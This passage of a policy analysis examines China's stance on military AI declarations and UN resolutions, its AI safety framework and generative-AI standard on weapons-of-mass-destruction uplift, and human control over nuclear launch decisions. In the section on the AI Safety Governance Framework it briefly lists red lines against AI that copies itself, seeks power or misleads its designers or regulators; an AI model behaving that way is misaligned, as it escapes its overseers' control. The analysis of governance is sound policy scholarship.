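| | Call to Action, 2023 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Endorsed | Stayed out | Declined | Declined |
| United States | Endorsed | Led | Endorsed | Declined |
| Human control | Humans stay responsible and oversee AI | Responsible chain of command; systems can be deactivated | Human judgement and control over the use of force | AI supports human judgement; involvement depends on context |
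| Nuclear weapons | None | None | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | None |
| Testing | Warning against premature adoption | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Further talks on testing | Testing in doctrine and procurement; certification where appropriate |
| Follow-up | Dialogue and sharing of lessons | Implementation, public information, regular meetings | Dialogue and exchange of good practice | Audit trails, incident reports, responsible officials, voluntary visits |

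The wording on human control is firmer in the Blueprint than in the Call to Action, but softer again in the Pathways, which allow the degree of human involvement to vary with the operation, the technology and even the operator's fatigue. The Pathways do not use the phrase "human control", although Spain, as host, had emphasised "human responsibility and control at all times", according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Exteriores clausura en A Coruña el mayor debate mundial*. Li went further than the Pathways when he said that weapon systems must always remain under human control. It is therefore very unlikely that China refused the Pathways for demanding too much human control.

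Only the Blueprint mentions nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the Pathways left it out. Researchers at RSIS were not surprised, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

The trend is clearer on testing and follow-up. The 2023 Call to Action noted that untested systems could cause accidents. By 2026 governments were recommending that armed forces take specific steps, which an auditor could later check. The Blueprint is an exception because it commits its endorsers only to further discussion of testing. It is less demanding on testing than the earlier American declaration.

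### The General Assembly resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN. South Korea's foreign ministry said the two countries had worked on a resolution since early 2024 and had aimed for a balanced text. The General Assembly adopted it that year as resolution 79/239, and states responded by sending the Secretary-General their views on the subject.

In April 2025, China submitted *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* to the UN, setting out five principles, which Li would repeat in Spain. First, major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or to damage the legitimate security interests of others. Second, people should remain ultimately responsible and control the relevant weapon systems. Third, military AI should serve peace and comply with humanitarian law. Fourth, governments should assess risks early, train their personnel and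 reduce the danger of proliferation, without hindering innovation or peaceful use. The fifth principle is multilateralism, with support for the UN. China did not specify what might proliferate, so it is unclear whether the fourth principle covers AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia voted against it. China is not listed among the opponents or abstainers, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. A vote in favour is much more likely, because China abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons at the same meeting and so must have been present.

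States that supported the second resolution agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report, existing and proposed norms, and next steps, but they did not accept any limits on military AI. At the exchanges on 15 June 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said that its responsible use mattered for everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

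Shen had told students in Geneva two months earlier that China wanted to preserve the UN's leading role and base rules on thorough consultation and consensus, as reported in People's Daily Online's *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026). The Ministry of National Defence was blunter in March 2026, when its spokesman, Jiang Bin, was asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He said that unrestricted military use, and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war.

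Chinese officials have therefore said much the same thing at summits for years, whether or not China endorsed the resulting text. Their statements show which principles China favours, but not why it endorsed some texts and declined others.

### Four possible explanations

Outsiders can at least check each likely motive against the five decisions, counting the 2025 resolution as one that China supported.

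| China's decision | Objection to a clause | Preference for the UN | Refusal of limits that Washington rejects | Reluctance to accept specific duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Call to Action | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Stayed out of the Political Declaration | No obvious clause | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Declined the Blueprint | Fits (nuclear clause) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits in part |
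| Declined the Pathways | No obvious clause | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Supported the 2025 resolution | Fits | Fits | Says little, as it set no limits | Fits |

China may have declined to endorse the Blueprint because it disliked a clause, most likely the one on nuclear weapons. The wording came from a 2022 paper written by three other nuclear powers without China. The phrase "informing and executing" is also broad. It could cover software that interprets radar signals before a leader has decided anything, and a government might accept human control over the launch order but not over every system that feeds into it. Two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping affirmed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that China objected to the wording or the setting more than to the principle.

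Other passages in the Blueprint might also explain why China declined to endorse it in Seoul. Its endorsers wanted "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from irresponsible actors, which a Chinese official could have read as support for American export controls. They also acknowledged the US-led declaration, which China had not joined. Either passage, or the nuclear sentence, might have been reason enough. None of them explains why China also declined to endorse the A Coruña document, from which the drafters had dropped all three.

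China may prefer to address military AI through the UN. Chinese officials come closer to giving this reason than any other, and it fits four of the five decisions. It also partly fits the fifth, since China recommended the UN route even as it endorsed the Call to Action. China's objection would then be to summits run by American allies rather than to the countries themselves, because the resolution it apparently supported in 2025 had the same two sponsors as REAIM.

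But China did endorse a declaration at a REAIM summit in 2023, possibly because the UN then had no separate process on military AI and the summits were new. China also does not support every text on military AI that comes before the UN. In the same December 2025 session, it abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons. It must also have abstained on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, since RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, and China is not among the nine opponents.

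The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible rules but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. By this reasoning, China declined the Pathways in 2026 because the United States would not have been committed to them. The motive is plausible, but if it were the main one, China should have been more willing to join when the United States did.

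China had earlier declined both the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote, and the Blueprint, which the United States endorsed. Joining either would have put China under the same political commitments as its rival. The United States changed its position between Seoul and A Coruña, but China's refusal in 2026 repeated its decision in 2024, so the American refusal isn't needed to explain it. The lack of an American endorsement may have made refusing easier, since nobody could single China out, but there is no sign that China would have endorsed the Pathways if the United States had.

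China may be reluctant to accept specific duties. It endorsed the least demanding declaration and apparently supported a resolution that only arranged talks, but it did not join the two texts with the most detailed instructions for armed forces. This explanation fits the Blueprint less well, because most of it is about as general as the Call to Action, so the nuclear clause is probably part of the reason China did not join.

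China's responses to most texts in the record don't show whether it acted from this motive or from a preference for the UN, because the detailed texts came from outside the UN and the UN resolution on military AI was general. However, China endorsed the Call to Action, a general text from outside the UN, and abstained on the UN resolution on nuclear command systems, which made a specific demand. Both choices fit the content of the text rather than the forum, although China might have abstained on the resolution only because nuclear weapons are so sensitive.

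Other governments shared China's reluctance. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process in A Coruña, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe. Both may have contributed to the fall in endorsers from 61 in Seoul to 45 in A Coruña.

This explanation also has a weakness, because China has proposed some specific limits itself. Its condition that people must be able to suspend an autonomous weapon at any time is stricter than anything in the Pathways. More exactly, China has avoided duties that would let outsiders see how its armed forces apply the rules. China's 2022 paper left the measures for acceptable weapons to each government, whereas states that endorse the American declaration must release information on implementation, and the Pathways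 encourage states to share their methods for legal review and risk assessment. China could meet Li's promise of "policy transparency" by publishing principles, which it already does.

Even so, the Pathways made information-sharing voluntary and allowed exceptions for national security, so China could have endorsed the text without disclosing anything. A dislike of specific duties therefore probably wasn't China's only reason for declining, and its preference for rules made at the UN may have been decisive. If the Assembly voted on the Pathways' recommendations about testing, audit trails and incident reports, China's vote would help to show which motive matters more.

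## Official Chinese rules on AI and weapons of mass destruction

The Chinese government shares the scientists' concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction, but it has not adopted their red line. A Chinese standards committee has listed the danger in its guidance for AI developers since 2024, but the national standard for testing chatbots and similar services does not mention it.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

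TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, first published the guidance on 9 September 2024 as the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. In version 1.0, the committee warned of AI "greatly reducing" the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

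This describes uplift, and "greatly", like "substantially" in the Beijing statement, sets a threshold without giving a number. The committee's list of activities is wider than the scientists' because it includes acquiring and using a weapon as well as designing one. But the committee mentioned only non-experts, so its description doesn't cover a trained virologist who uses AI to make a pathogen more dangerous.

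The Beijing signatories had presented their five red lines to senior officials six months earlier, and version 1.0 lists counterparts to four of them: the weapons, AI that copies itself, AI that seeks power, and AI that automatically finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. It does not list AI that misleads its designers or regulators. The scientists may have influenced the drafters, but the overlap doesn't prove it, because China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, as MIRI notes, and experts in many countries were discussing the same dangers.

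TC260 asked developers to keep "sensitive data in high-risk fields", such as weapons of mass destruction, out of their training data. It wanted companies to remove features that people might abuse and to better trace how customers use a system, so that nobody could use it to make such weapons. Anyone who supplies a model abroad should comply with export controls. The committee also proposed registering systems above a certain level of computing power, much as the scientists had proposed registering models above a certain capability. Developers should test their models regularly and write detailed reports, but the advice on testing does not mention weapons.

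None of this is legally binding. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classifies the framework as applying mainly to the private sector. The framework includes some advice for government departments that use AI, but nothing about a government's own weapons research.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, after consulting universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters now described the risk as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons. They noted that a model's general training data may include basic knowledge about them, and that some systems also look up documents while answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation). In the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025)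 quotes their warning that "extremists or terrorists" could use such systems to learn how to design, make and use the weapons, "undermining existing control regimes".

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. They also list weapons misuse among the areas where the framework has changed significantly. The change is smaller than that suggests, because version 1.0 already included the risk and an instruction to developers to exclude sensitive training data, in almost the same words. Version 2.0 mainly adds an explanation of how models acquire the knowledge and who might want it.

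Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that version 2.0, issued in 2025, brought dangers such as using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction "into policy considerations". TC260 had issued version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Two weeks earlier, the newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to risks where AI and biology meet.

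### Would filtering the data work?

The scientists who met in London also favour filtering, at least for open-weight models. Filtering has a clear advantage over refusals, because a user who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing but must find the knowledge that was filtered out elsewhere.

TC260's own account of the risk suggests that filtering training data won't be enough. If ordinary scientific texts contain the foundations of weapons knowledge, a developer can't remove all of it without making the model worse at chemistry and medicine. Version 1.0 leaves the developer to decide which data are "sensitive". Filtering also doesn't prevent retrieval, so a model trained on carefully cleaned data can still find a paper online and explain it to the user.

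Tracing the end use helps with retrieval as long as the model runs on a company's servers, where staff can look for suspicious patterns in the questions. It doesn't help once people have downloaded the weights. Version 2.0 acknowledges that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only countermeasure it proposes is to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from these models to others. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying but consider the acknowledgement significant, because the government has generally supported open models and had not previously discussed their risks in such an authoritative document.

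### The national standard for generative AI

The framework's effect on developers depends on which parts the authorities turn into standards and regulations. Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen faster in China than in the United States. TC260 published a draft plan of the necessary standards only four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and some standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

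China's rules on AI and weapons of mass destruction have not developed as quickly. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is the country's basic safety standard for generative AI. TC260 administers the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But Chinese rules require services that can shape public opinion to register, and the standard supports their registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

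The standard covers anyone who provides generative AI services to the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. It does not clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run, or a laboratory or army that builds a system for its own use.

An appendix lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern political content and public order, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list includes promoting terrorism and endangering national security, but not weapons of mass destruction. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but each developer would have to reach that conclusion on its own.

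Suppose a company trains a chatbot partly on a large collection of virology papers. The standard rules out a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy, which mainly means content with one of the first 29 risks. Scientific papers contain almost no such content, so the collection would pass, even if it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

The company must then test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Fifty questions on terrorism would make up 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank. If the sample had the same mix, the model could answer every terrorism question unacceptably and still pass this test, provided it did well on the rest. The company must also use a separate set of at least 500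 questions to check whether the model refuses when it should, but again the only categories this set must cover are political content and discrimination.

The rule on refusals may work against the scientists' aim. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The rule has a sensible reason, since a chatbot that refuses too many questions isn't useful. But someone seeking help with a weapon would probably not mention the weapon. They might ask why a cell culture keeps dying, which isn't obviously extreme, so under the standard the model should answer.

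Tsinghua University, Peking University and RealAI, the company run by Beijing statement signatory Tian Tian, were among the organisations that drafted the standard. Some of the signatories' institutions therefore helped write China's technical rules, but it is unknown whether any of them proposed adding weapons to the list. The American research centre CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

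TC260's advice about filtering would fit naturally in a companion standard on training data. CSET translated a draft of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and its translators explain that "safety" includes both protecting people from physical harm and censoring criticism of the Communist Party. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy of the full final text when it published the translation.

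Other recent rules add little. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to include a clause on AI, but Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. Concordia AI also found only a brief reference to the risks of the most advanced models in new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. Its *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists the six priorities for the year that TC260 published in April, including the grading of applications, safety guardrails and AI agents. Weapons could come under guardrails or grading, but do not appear by name in any priority.

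Sheehan and Singer think China has written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The standard's list of risks fits that account well. They think the attention to weapons in version 2.0 shows that officials are trying to prepare for larger dangers while keeping content control a priority. President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 also suggests this. He called for laws, monitoring and early warning to "prevent abuses and malicious use", which could cover weapons.

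### Testing models for dangerous knowledge

Version 2.0 recommended "establishing an AI safety assessment system". According to Sheehan and Singer, a growing number of Chinese organisations test models for safety, but China is still behind the United States in evaluating the risks of frontier AI.

The best-known state benchmark comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The ChinAI newsletter's translation of a CAICT report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, shows that little of the testing was made public. The results CAICT published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as facts, and included nothing on weapons. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time.

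More of the public information comes from Concordia AI, which is not a government body. On 19 July 2026, it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The following month, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The index gives reason to look more closely, but it does not measure uplift. Concordia is not a neutral observer, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful. Still, if the rise is real, TC260's 2024 warning is more urgent now. A company can still meet the national standard without running any tests of this kind.

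### Biological and chemical weapons

China also addresses these weapons in its arms control documents. The most complete is the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, which mentions AI in its chapter on chemical weapons but not in its chapter on biological weapons.

In the chemical chapter, the government wrote that security concerns about AI and dual-use chemicals (which have both industrial and military uses) are "becoming increasingly prominent". It added that China had hosted an international workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says the document appears to be the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the connection between AI and dual-use chemicals. Concordia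 suggests the drafters may have simply wanted to show off the workshop.

It is more surprising that the government didn't mention AI in connection with biology, because the scientists' case is strongest there. The government did warn that people might misuse new biotechnologies, and it warned elsewhere in the paper that scientific progress had complicated the risk of non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It probably considers AI relevant to biology, since TC260 had by then included biological weapons in both versions of its framework.

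The division of work within the government may partly explain this. The white paper lists the bodies that carry out the Biological Weapons Convention in China, including the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, science and public security, the health commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list does not name the CAC, which guided the work on the AI framework, but it ends with "other institutions", which may include the CAC. If the CAC is not involved, the officials who know most about biological weapons and those who regulate chatbots could each leave the subject to the other.

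China does want stronger enforcement of the convention itself. It supports negotiating a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" and creating a new global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. This goes well beyond its proposal on autonomous weapons, which left enforcement to each government. China also has experience with chemical inspections. According to the white paper, international inspectors had visited sites in China 701 times by the end of 2024, including 508 visits to civilian industrial facilities. China says no other party has received more inspections or declared more industrial facilities.

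A verification protocol would do little about AI uplift. Inspectors visit factories and laboratories that a state has declared or that others suspect, whereas the scientists fear a small, unknown group using a model on a rented computer. Verification would matter more if a government used AI in a secret biological programme, a case the London declaration leaves out. China gives up little by supporting a protocol while governments remain far from agreeing on one, but if they did agree, it would have to open its own biological facilities to inspectors.

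Export controls bind companies more directly than any other part of this system. New regulations on dual-use items, which took effect in December 2024, cover goods and technologies with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile uses. The government says it investigates violations. TC260 told AI developers to comply with export controls but did not say which models, if any, the controls cover.

Extending export controls to AI models would be awkward for China. It has campaigned for years against what it considers the abuse of these controls, and in 2021 it brought a resolution to the UN on the right of all states to the peaceful use of technology. The General Assembly adopted new versions in two later sessions. The London participants' proposal to vet users raises a similar problem, because China defends developing countries' access to technology and would ask who does the vetting. Vetting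 is compatible with that access if the same test applies to researchers everywhere, but China would be unlikely to accept a list of approved institutions drawn up in Washington.

### The Tianjin Guidelines

The white paper also shows how the Chinese state can adopt rules that scientists wrote. In July 2021, Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists to prevent the misuse of biological research. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, endorsed them. Four years later, the government presented them in the white paper as one of China's contributions to global biosecurity.

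The AI red lines also began as a text that Chinese and foreign scientists negotiated and then took to officials, but the white paper does not mention the red lines. Guidelines for codes of conduct encourage scientists and their institutions to behave responsibly, so a state can praise them without passing a law or giving anything up. The Beijing red line would require more of the government, because it would stop companies from releasing certain products and, read literally, would apply to the state's own laboratories.

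The Tianjin example is therefore encouraging for the signatories only in showing that foreign co-authors do not prevent the Chinese government from claiming a text as its own. The London declaration's advice on screening DNA orders and vetting users looks easier for the government to adopt in this way than the original prohibition.

### A risk to manage or a line not to cross?

| Text | How it treats AI help with these weapons | Whose misuse it covers | Stated consequence |
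|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Prohibition | All "actors", including states | Loss of market access for countries with weak rules |
| London declaration, 2026 | Danger to reduce (biological only) | Non-state actors | Restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Risk to manage | Non-experts | No legal penalty |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Risk to manage | Extremists and terrorists | No legal penalty |
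| Generative AI standard, 2025 | Not named | Not specified | Failed assessment, but not for this risk specifically |

TC260 takes a risk management approach, saying developers "should" exclude data and trace uses to make misuse less likely. Under a red line, a developer who has taken every recommended precaution must still stop if the model gives people substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. Version 1.0 contains no instruction to withhold such a model. The practical difference may be small for companies that take the advice seriously, and developers can start managing risks before anyone has agreed on a threshold. But risk management gives officials much weaker grounds for objecting when a company wants to release a dangerous model.

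The official AI texts are about private misuse, and Chinese foreign policy experts have adopted the same focus. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors such as terrorist groups and transnational criminal gangs. The collection grew out of meetings with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich that February. The scientists' London declaration also covers only private misuse. The scientists and the government were therefore closer on this point in 2026 than in 2024, mostly because the scientists had narrowed their text.

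The two conventions already restrict what states can do with biological and chemical weapons. In the white paper, China opposed the use of chemical weapons by any state, group or individual. A Chinese military laboratory that developed a nerve agent as a weapon would violate China's treaty obligations whether or not it used AI. The conventions therefore cover most of what the AI texts leave out about these weapons, but they don't cover nuclear weapons, which China lawfully possesses and is modernising. The Beijing sentence, if read literally, rules out AI help with China's own warheads, and no official Chinese text on AI comes close to doing that.

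The consequences TC260 mentions mostly fall on users. Under version 1.0, service providers should reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse the system and should report safety incidents to the authorities. Under the national standard, providers should also suspend users who keep entering illegal content. A developer could presumably be prosecuted under China's general criminal law for knowingly helping a terrorist, but that would come after the harm. In 2023 the scientists at Oxford asked governments to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line. The CAC has the means to do this, since it can already keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers.

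## Human control over nuclear weapons

A government that owns nuclear weapons could use AI to design better warheads or to help decide when to fire the ones it has. The scientists' Beijing red line, read literally, rules out using AI to design warheads, and China has never accepted that restriction. President Xi Jinping has accepted a limit on AI's role in deciding when to fire, but only for the final decision.

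### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that governments should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made the nuclear statement.

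The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since repeated it in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report for that April's treaty review, using the same words as the White House about human control.

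The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. Taken literally, it would also rule out a system without AI that launched missiles automatically when a sensor tripped. But the two presidents affirmed a "need" and did not promise any particular action. They also did not define human control or arrange for either side to verify what the other does. Verification would be very difficult because no nuclear power wants foreigners to examine the software in its command system.

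Dawn's headline, "no AI control over nuclear weapons", goes further than the presidents' statement. Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, people or machines have to detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and prepare a list of responses. Any launch order then has to reach the missile crews. The statement covers none of these steps, so a government could use AI in all of them and still comply.

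A human can make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the statement requires, and still be misled by an early-warning system. Suppose a system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and sensor faults, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It is right about these events 99.99 per cent of the time but still produces about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, an alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. A leader who knew only the accuracy figure might think the alarm was almost certainly real and order a counterstrike.

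Warning systems without AI raise false alarms too. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives reasons why AI could make the problem worse. Engineers have few real examples to train a model on, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data to make the model ignore certain threats. Operators under pressure may also trust a machine's advice too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

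On the other hand, better software might recognise a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. Nobody outside the nuclear establishments can say which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the system. The Lima statement leaves that judgement to each government.

### China's abstention in 2025

A year later, Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to go further with a draft resolution on nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the draft as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of putting AI into these systems.

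The UN General Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

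The Assembly didn't define a command system, but RSIS defines it as covering situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and executing orders. By that definition, the resolution covers far more than the Lima statement. The resolution also takes note of the French and British wording, which also appears in the Seoul Blueprint, about actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

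| | Biden–Xi statement | French and British formula | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control and involvement | Human control and oversight |
| Warning and analysis before it | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered, on RSIS's definition |
| Carrying out the order | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
| Published national policy | Not requested | Not requested | Urged |
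| China's response | Affirmed it | Declined the Seoul Blueprint, which used similar words | Abstained |

The resolution covers more systems, but its standard may be looser. "Oversight" could mean that an officer watches a screen while software does the work, and the Assembly did not say how closely anyone must watch.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The other four nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against, as did Israel and North Korea. China therefore took the mildest position of the five, but it did not support a text in which the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar ones.

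China explained its vote in the First Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). RSIS summarises the explanation only as similar to those of the other nuclear-armed states, which leaves China's reasons unclear because those states gave different ones. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for command systems. Russia called the initiative premature and wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first.

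Some states without nuclear weapons also had doubts about the text, including its balance. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but abstained on a paragraph about the technical limits of AI because it seemed to mix general digital risks with those specific to AI. Switzerland also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. In the plenary, 104 states supported that paragraph, 14 fewer than supported the whole resolution.

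China may have had another reason, since it objects to common standards for nuclear transparency. Shortly before the committee vote, its delegate criticised a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament for trying to make transparency a uniform standard, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He said each state should decide on such measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. The AI resolution's request for published policies raises the same issue, but the objection is weaker here because the Assembly allowed an exception for national security and made reporting on the policies voluntary.

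China abstained even though it has supported other UN resolutions on nuclear weapons. Its 2026 treaty report lists several, including one calling for a convention to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States, the United Kingdom and France regularly put to a vote. China seems more comfortable with a broad ban on use, which is unlikely to take effect soon, than with a request about how it runs its own command system.

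The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. India told the First Committee on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Coverage of the session does not make clear whether states voted on a successor to resolution 80/23, so China's 2025 abstention remains the best guide to its position.

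According to its statement, India accepts, as China does, that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it also abstained on the broader resolution. France and the United Kingdom accept a wider principle of human control but voted against the resolution. Nuclear-armed states are generally more willing to declare human control themselves than to let others define what it requires.

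### No first use and early warning

China's best-known nuclear commitment, never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", does not mention machines. China says it is the only one of the five treaty-recognised nuclear powers to have made this commitment. Ambassador Shen Jian again called for a treaty or political statement on mutual no-first-use in a February speech to the Conference on Disarmament, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (Shen, 2026).

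China's no-first-use promise limits when it may use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement concerns who decides to use them. The two overlap in practice because a state that will only retaliate has to know whether it has been attacked. If China waited until a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory, a false alarm from an AI system could not trigger a counterstrike by itself. If it were prepared to fire while enemy missiles were still in the air, it would depend on its warning system and might have only minutes to check a warning.

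The 2026 report doesn't make clear whether China would wait for a nuclear attack to land before retaliating or launch on warning. It says China would counterattack if it "suffers a nuclear attack", which suggests waiting. But it also says China is improving "strategic early warning, command and control" and "rapid response", which would make an earlier response possible. These improvements don't prove that China plans to launch on warning, since earlier warning also gives leaders time to take shelter and disperse their forces. But they do mean that the quality of the warning still matters under a no-first-use policy.

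The report describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with forces executing the orders of the Central Military Commission. This gives China's leaders a strong reason of their own not to let a machine make the final decision. But the same desire for control could make automation attractive lower in the chain of command. Software that sent an order straight to the missiles would execute it accurately, but it would also remove the officers who might notice that something was wrong. The Lima statement does not require keeping those officers.

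The government mentions AI only once in the report's chapter on nuclear disarmament, when it recalls the Lima statement. The passages on early warning and command do not mention AI. Shen discussed nuclear weapons and military AI in separate parts of his speech and did not connect them. He asked for an international framework for the military use of AI and stronger risk prevention, but did not say whether either should cover nuclear forces.

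### Who should act first?

Both documents also contain China's usual argument that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals should cut them first. Shen said it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to ask China to join talks with the United States and Russia, because its arsenal is much smaller. The United States rejects this, and its delegation told the First Committee in November 2025 that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War.

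The argument also depends on which states count as having a large arsenal. Japan's 2025 draft referred to the "three states with the largest nuclear arsenals", and China objected that the phrase departed from the existing consensus and would help one superpower avoid its responsibilities. China voted against that draft and, in October 2026, against its successor, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

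China has not publicly applied the argument to AI in nuclear command, and it would not fit well. A smaller power that gives up warheads before its rivals do may become less secure, but keeping a human in charge of launches does not require giving up any. Early warning is the one plausible exception, because a state with fewer missiles has more to fear from a surprise attack that destroys most of them and may therefore value faster detection more than its rivals do. That could make China reluctant to restrict AI in warning systems, but it is no reason to let a machine decide whether to launch.

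### Later talks with the United States

The Lima statement came at the end of Biden's presidency. The United States did not withdraw it by voting against resolution 80/23 in 2025, because a government can accept the principle and still dislike a UN text. The April 2026 report is good evidence that China still stands by the statement, since the government included it in an official account of its nuclear policy seventeen months later.

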